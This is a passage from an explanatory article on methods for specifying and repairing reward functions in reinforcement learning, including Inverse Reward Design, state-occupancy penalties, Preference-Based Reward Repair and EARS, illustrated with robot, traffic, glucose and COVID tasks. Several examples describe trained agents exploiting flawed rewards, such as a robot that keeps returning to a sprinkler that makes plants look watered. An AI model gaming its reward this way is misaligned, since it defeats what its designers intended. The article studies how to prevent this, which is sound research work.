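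Participants changed their weights about as often with the coefficient (44 times on average) as without it (50 times). Tuning with the coefficient is still trial and error, although each trial takes a moment instead of a training run. Many settings of eight weights can also satisfy 15 comparisons, so a designer who keeps adjusting until the score is high may end up with a reward that fits those clips but few others.

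A computer can adjust the weights instead. The 2026 paper replaces the count of agreements with a smooth function, tanh(α × difference in return), which approaches 1 for a clear agreement and −1 for a clear disagreement. The computer can then increase the average of this function step by step. Weights learned this way from the 148 human choices led to landings on the pad in 70% of attempts, compared with 50% for the usual cross-entropy method, but the difference was not significant. The hand-written reward that comes with the task achieved 100%.

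The smooth score differs from cross-entropy mainly in how it treats labels that strongly contradict the current reward. Cross-entropy keeps adjusting the weights to fit such labels, while the smooth score gives them almost no influence. This helps if the labels are mistakes, but it could do harm if the labels are right and the reward is badly wrong. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the smooth score gave an average lap of 270.7 seconds, compared with 277.7 for cross-entropy and 276.0 for the default reward. The researchers labelled the pairs in that test by lap time, not by human preference.

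### A written reward as evidence of what its author meant

A ranking can reveal faults only in situations that somebody thought to include. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) deals with situations that the designer never considered. The robot treats the written reward as evidence about the goal rather than a definition of it, and infers which true rewards would have led a reasonable designer to write this one for the environment she had in mind.

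In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects only dirt and grass, so her reward has no penalty for lava. If the robot encountered lava and followed the reward literally, it would go straight across.

Write w for the weights of a possible true reward, w̃ for the weights she wrote and M for the environment she was thinking of. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals (steps, cells of grass and so on) when the robot optimises w̃ in M. The model assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in M, as judged by the true reward. Bayes' rule then gives

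P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is how plausible w was beforehand, and w·φ̃ is the true return of the behaviour that her reward produces. A larger β means more trust in her skill. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written, so a w that scores every behaviour highly is not judged more probable for that reason.

Suppose the robot in M can go round the grass in 8 steps or take a 5-step short cut that includes 3 steps on grass (the numbers are invented). The robot loses 1 point per step, and the designer has written a reward that sends it round the grass. For simplicity, assume that she could only have written a reward that sends it one way or the other, and that β = 1.

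| Possible true reward | True return, going round | True return, short cut | Chance that she would send the robot round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass costs 2 extra points | −8 | −11 | 1 / (1 + exp(−3)) = 0.95 |
| Grass costs nothing extra | −8 | −5 | 1 / (1 + exp(3)) = 0.05 |

If both were equally plausible beforehand, the robot is now 95% sure that she dislikes grass. Suppose it is also unsure whether lava carries an extra 10-point penalty or none. M contains no lava, so each route has the same return under either possibility. The robot's belief therefore stays at 50-50, and the missing penalty is not evidence that lava is safe.

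A robot that is unsure how bad lava is may still cross it. On a new map, it can cross one cell of lava and arrive in 4 steps, or avoid the lava and arrive in 10. The robot loses 4 + 5 = 9 points on average if it crosses and 10 if it goes round, so a robot that maximises its expected return will cross. In the worst case, however, it loses 14 points by crossing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot plan for the worst of the plausible rewards, which makes it go round.

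In simulated grid worlds, this cautious robot avoided lava much better than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of the ground. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted the ground into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The cautious robot had a harder inference to make because the designer's reward was no longer a simple weighted sum of the raw measurements.

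The method needs no labels, but it requires solving a planning problem for each candidate reward, which takes a lot of computation in large worlds. Planning for the worst case also keeps the robot away from unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They suggest that the robot should ask the designer instead.

A more basic problem is that the model assumes the designer's reward works well in the environment she had in mind. The experts in Booth and colleagues' study often wrote rewards that failed to express the task they were working on. The model allows for random mistakes by the designer but not for systematic ones, such as forgetting that rewards add up over time. The paper reports no experiments with human designers and leaves them to later work.

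### Staying close to a known policy

A designer may already have a policy that behaves acceptably, such as an old version of the robot's software. She can then leave the reward as it is and penalise the new policy for departing from this reference policy. Training maximises

J_r̂(π) − β × F(π, π_ref),

where J_r̂ is the return under the written reward, F measures how much the two policies differ, and β here sets the strength of the penalty. Developers of language models commonly use this method, with an F that compares the probabilities of the actions each policy would choose.

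Comparing policies by their actions can be misleading when one action can change everything that follows. Suppose the robot's reference policy turns off the pavement into the road at a certain corner on one shift in 100, and a new policy always turns there. Whether or not they turn, both policies then roll straight ahead for the remaining 999 steps of the shift.

The usual measure of difference is the KL divergence. It is log(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6 at the corner and zero at every other step, so it averages 0.0046 per step. By this measure the policies are almost the same, but the new robot spends nearly the whole shift in the road, while the old one spends about 1% of its time there. If F instead compares how often each policy visits each place, the divergence is about 4.6, a thousand times larger.

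*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposed penalties of this second kind, which compare the states the policies visit, or the states and actions together. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, these penalties often produce better policies than a penalty on actions alone. The evidence comes from simulated tasks with a known true reward, not from human judges.

This approach requires an estimate of how often each policy visits each state, and a reference policy that is already fairly good. A large β keeps the new policy close to the reference policy, including its faults, while a small β lets it exploit the hand-written reward. If the reference policy is poor, there may be no value of β that works.

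### Adding a learned correction

Preference-Based Reward Repair, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues presented in 2025 and have since revised, changes the reward itself. It keeps the formula that the designer wrote and adds a correction g, which a neural network learns from preference labels:

corrected reward = written reward + g.

In each round, the computer trains a policy on the current reward, a judge compares runs of this policy with runs of a reference policy, and the computer then refits g to all the labels collected so far. The reference policy can be a poor one because it serves only as a contrast.

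The network minimises a loss with three parts:

- The usual preference loss, based on the Bradley-Terry formula, falls as the corrected reward gives higher probability to the judge's choices.
- For pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly, a penalty of g(A)² + g(B)² discourages any correction to either run.
- For pairs that the written reward ranks wrongly, a penalty of g² on the preferred run encourages the network to lower the other run's score instead.

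The robot's fast shift scores 105 under the owner's formula and its careful shift scores 90, but the owner prefers the careful one. The network could reverse the ranking by adding 20 points to the careful shift or by subtracting 20 from the fast one. Only the addition would incur a penalty, which is 20² = 400 before averaging and weighting.

This preference for lowering scores is based on the idea that most reward hacking happens because a formula scores some bad behaviour too highly. Lowering that score also leaves untried options at their written values, so the next agent tries the best of those. If the network instead raised the score of whatever the reference policy does, the next agent would copy the reference policy.

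An example adapted from the paper, with invented numbers, shows how this can succeed or fail. The robot can take four routes, and the reference policy always takes the High Street.

| Route | Written reward | True reward, first town | True reward, second town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Canal path | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| High Street | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Park | 2 | 1 | 9 |

The robot first takes the main road. The judge prefers the High Street, so the correction lowers the main road's score below 3. The robot then takes the canal path, which the judge prefers to the High Street. The written reward also ranks it higher, so nothing more changes. In the first town, one correction is enough to find the best route. In the second, the robot never tries the park, and ends up with a route that beats the reference policy but is not the best.

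Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a similar result for the general case. If the judge makes no errors and compares runs by regret, the policy, once it stops changing, is at least as good as the reference policy. A version that explores more widely has stronger guarantees, but they left it out of their experiments because its calculations are intractable in large tasks.

### How many labels a repair takes

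The researchers tested the method on Pan and colleagues' traffic, COVID and glucose tasks, and on a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. In the glucose task, they swapped Pan and colleagues' two rewards, making health risk the true reward and financial cost the proxy.

In each round, a program compared every run of the new policy with every run of the reference policy.

| Task | Reference policy | Runs per policy | Labels per round | Labels after two rounds |
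|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | Trained to water only some of the plants | 19 | 361 | 722 |
| Traffic | Imitates a few drives by the Intelligent Driver Model | 19 | 361 | 722 |
| Glucose | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 39 | 1,521 | 3,042 |
| COVID | Imitates real governments | 79 | 6,241 | 12,482 |

After two rounds, the repaired rewards produced better policies than all the competing methods in three of the four tasks. In the traffic task, the method did about as well as learning a reward from scratch. It eventually outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks. It also outperformed the penalties on visited states, even though the researchers had used the true reward to choose the best version of those penalties. When they repeated the main comparisons with more random seeds, no competitor was significantly better in any task once labelling had begun.

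The competing methods failed in the tomato world, where visiting a plant earns true reward only the first time. After about 1,800 labels, the method that learns the reward from scratch rewarded every visit to a plant, so its robot stayed beside one plant for ever. Another method also corrected the written reward but compared only the agent's own runs with each other. Its robot kept returning to a sprinkler that made the plants look watered, and the method never learned from its labels about the plants on the other side of the grid.

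A program generated all of these labels by applying the true reward with Bradley-Terry noise. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that collecting so many from human experts would have been prohibitively expensive. At one minute per comparison of two 192-day lockdown policies, an expert would need about 208 hours to label two rounds of the COVID task. But the 6,241 pairs in each round come from only 158 runs, so the expert might save time by ranking the runs instead.

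Noise could also be a problem with real judges. In the tomato world, the results held up when the researchers made the labels slightly noisier, but got worse when they doubled the noise, which meant that a pair the program had labelled correctly 90% of the time was labelled correctly only 75% of the time. The method also needs a written reward that contains some information about the task. It did not recover good behaviour when the researchers started from a random reward, but using a random reference policy made little difference.

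In the glucose task, agents eventually got worse when they trained on the repaired reward for much longer than the agents used during the repair. A designer who reuses a repaired reward should therefore either stop training at about the point where those earlier agents stopped or collect new labels.

### Language models that write reward code

Designers can also describe the task and the available measurements to a language model, which writes the reward function as a program. Methods such as Eureka (2023) then repeatedly train an agent, observe what it does and revise the code. This automates the usual trial and error, but every revision still requires a training run. It also requires some way to judge the resulting behaviour, and if that is a score, it is another proxy.

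In September 2026, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* tested how well a language model writes rewards when it cannot revise them in this way. The researchers again used the traffic, COVID and glucose tasks, each with two true rewards. They gave the model either no description of the goal, a realistic description, or a very detailed description that another model had written after reading the true reward's code. They computed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient between each written reward and the true one on 500 runs.

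More detailed descriptions did not reliably help. When the goal was to minimise a diabetic patient's health risks, the average coefficient was 0.16 with no description, 0.27 with the realistic description and 0.21 with the detailed one. Each average comes from three attempts with widely varying results, but all three averages are far from 1. When the goal was only fast traffic, the detailed description led to a perfect score.

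### Questions about behaviour that nobody has produced

The same paper proposes EARS, a method that uses a language model to choose the features but learns their weights from preferences. In the first stage, one model plays a person with a stake in the task and another plays a facilitator. They discuss what might matter, turn it into a few measurable features, and guess a minimum and maximum for each. In the second stage, a program makes up runs by picking feature values within these ranges, so no agent has to act in reality or in a simulator. A judge then compares the runs.

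For the parcel robot, the features might be deliveries and collisions. The program could ask the owner whether she prefers 11 deliveries with one collision or 9 deliveries with none. If she chooses the 9, she considers a collision worse than losing two deliveries. If she then prefers 13 deliveries with one collision to 9 with none, she considers a collision less bad than losing four. At 10 points per delivery, the collision penalty should therefore be between 20 and 40 points, so her original 5 is too low.

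EARS selects questions like these, for which the sets of weights that fit her earlier answers still predict different answers. It would not include a question about whether she prefers 9 deliveries with a collision or without one, because every sensible set of weights predicts the same answer. It also limits each pair to two differences, which should make the choice easier.

In one test, a language model answered the questions after reading the detailed description of the goal. The table compares the resulting rewards with those that a model wrote directly from the same description.

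| Goal | Coefficient, written directly | Coefficient, EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, steady lockdowns | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Low health risk from diabetes | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Low treatment cost and risk of death | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Fast traffic at safe distances | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Fast traffic | 1.00 | 0.97 |

EARS helped most with the health-risk goal, and neither method came close to recovering the goal that combines speed with safe distances. For the sixth goal, a balance between lockdowns and infections, EARS reached only 0.32. In another test, a program with access to the true reward answered 1,000 or 2,000 questions, and EARS needed no more labels than methods that learn from real runs. However, EARS uses many more language model calls than direct writing does.

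The researchers did not train any agents on these rewards, because training in these tasks takes a lot of computation. A high coefficient is weaker evidence for a reward than a good policy trained on it, because a reward can rank recorded runs almost perfectly and still produce a bad policy. This happened with Tien and colleagues' feeding robot. The 500 runs used to test EARS came from agents that were learning the true reward, so they probably include few of the strange behaviours an agent might find when optimising a faulty one.

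EARS also cannot correct for a feature that the language models did not suggest. For example, if the models never mention lawns in their discussion, no answer about deliveries and collisions will protect the lawns.

No person has yet answered the program's questions in a published test. Some invented runs may be physically impossible, such as a pandemic with no restrictions and almost no infections, and the paper leaves open whether people can judge them sensibly. A doctor comparing two impossible courses of treatment might reject the question. Or she might answer according to what she thinks would really happen, and the program would then infer the wrong preferences.
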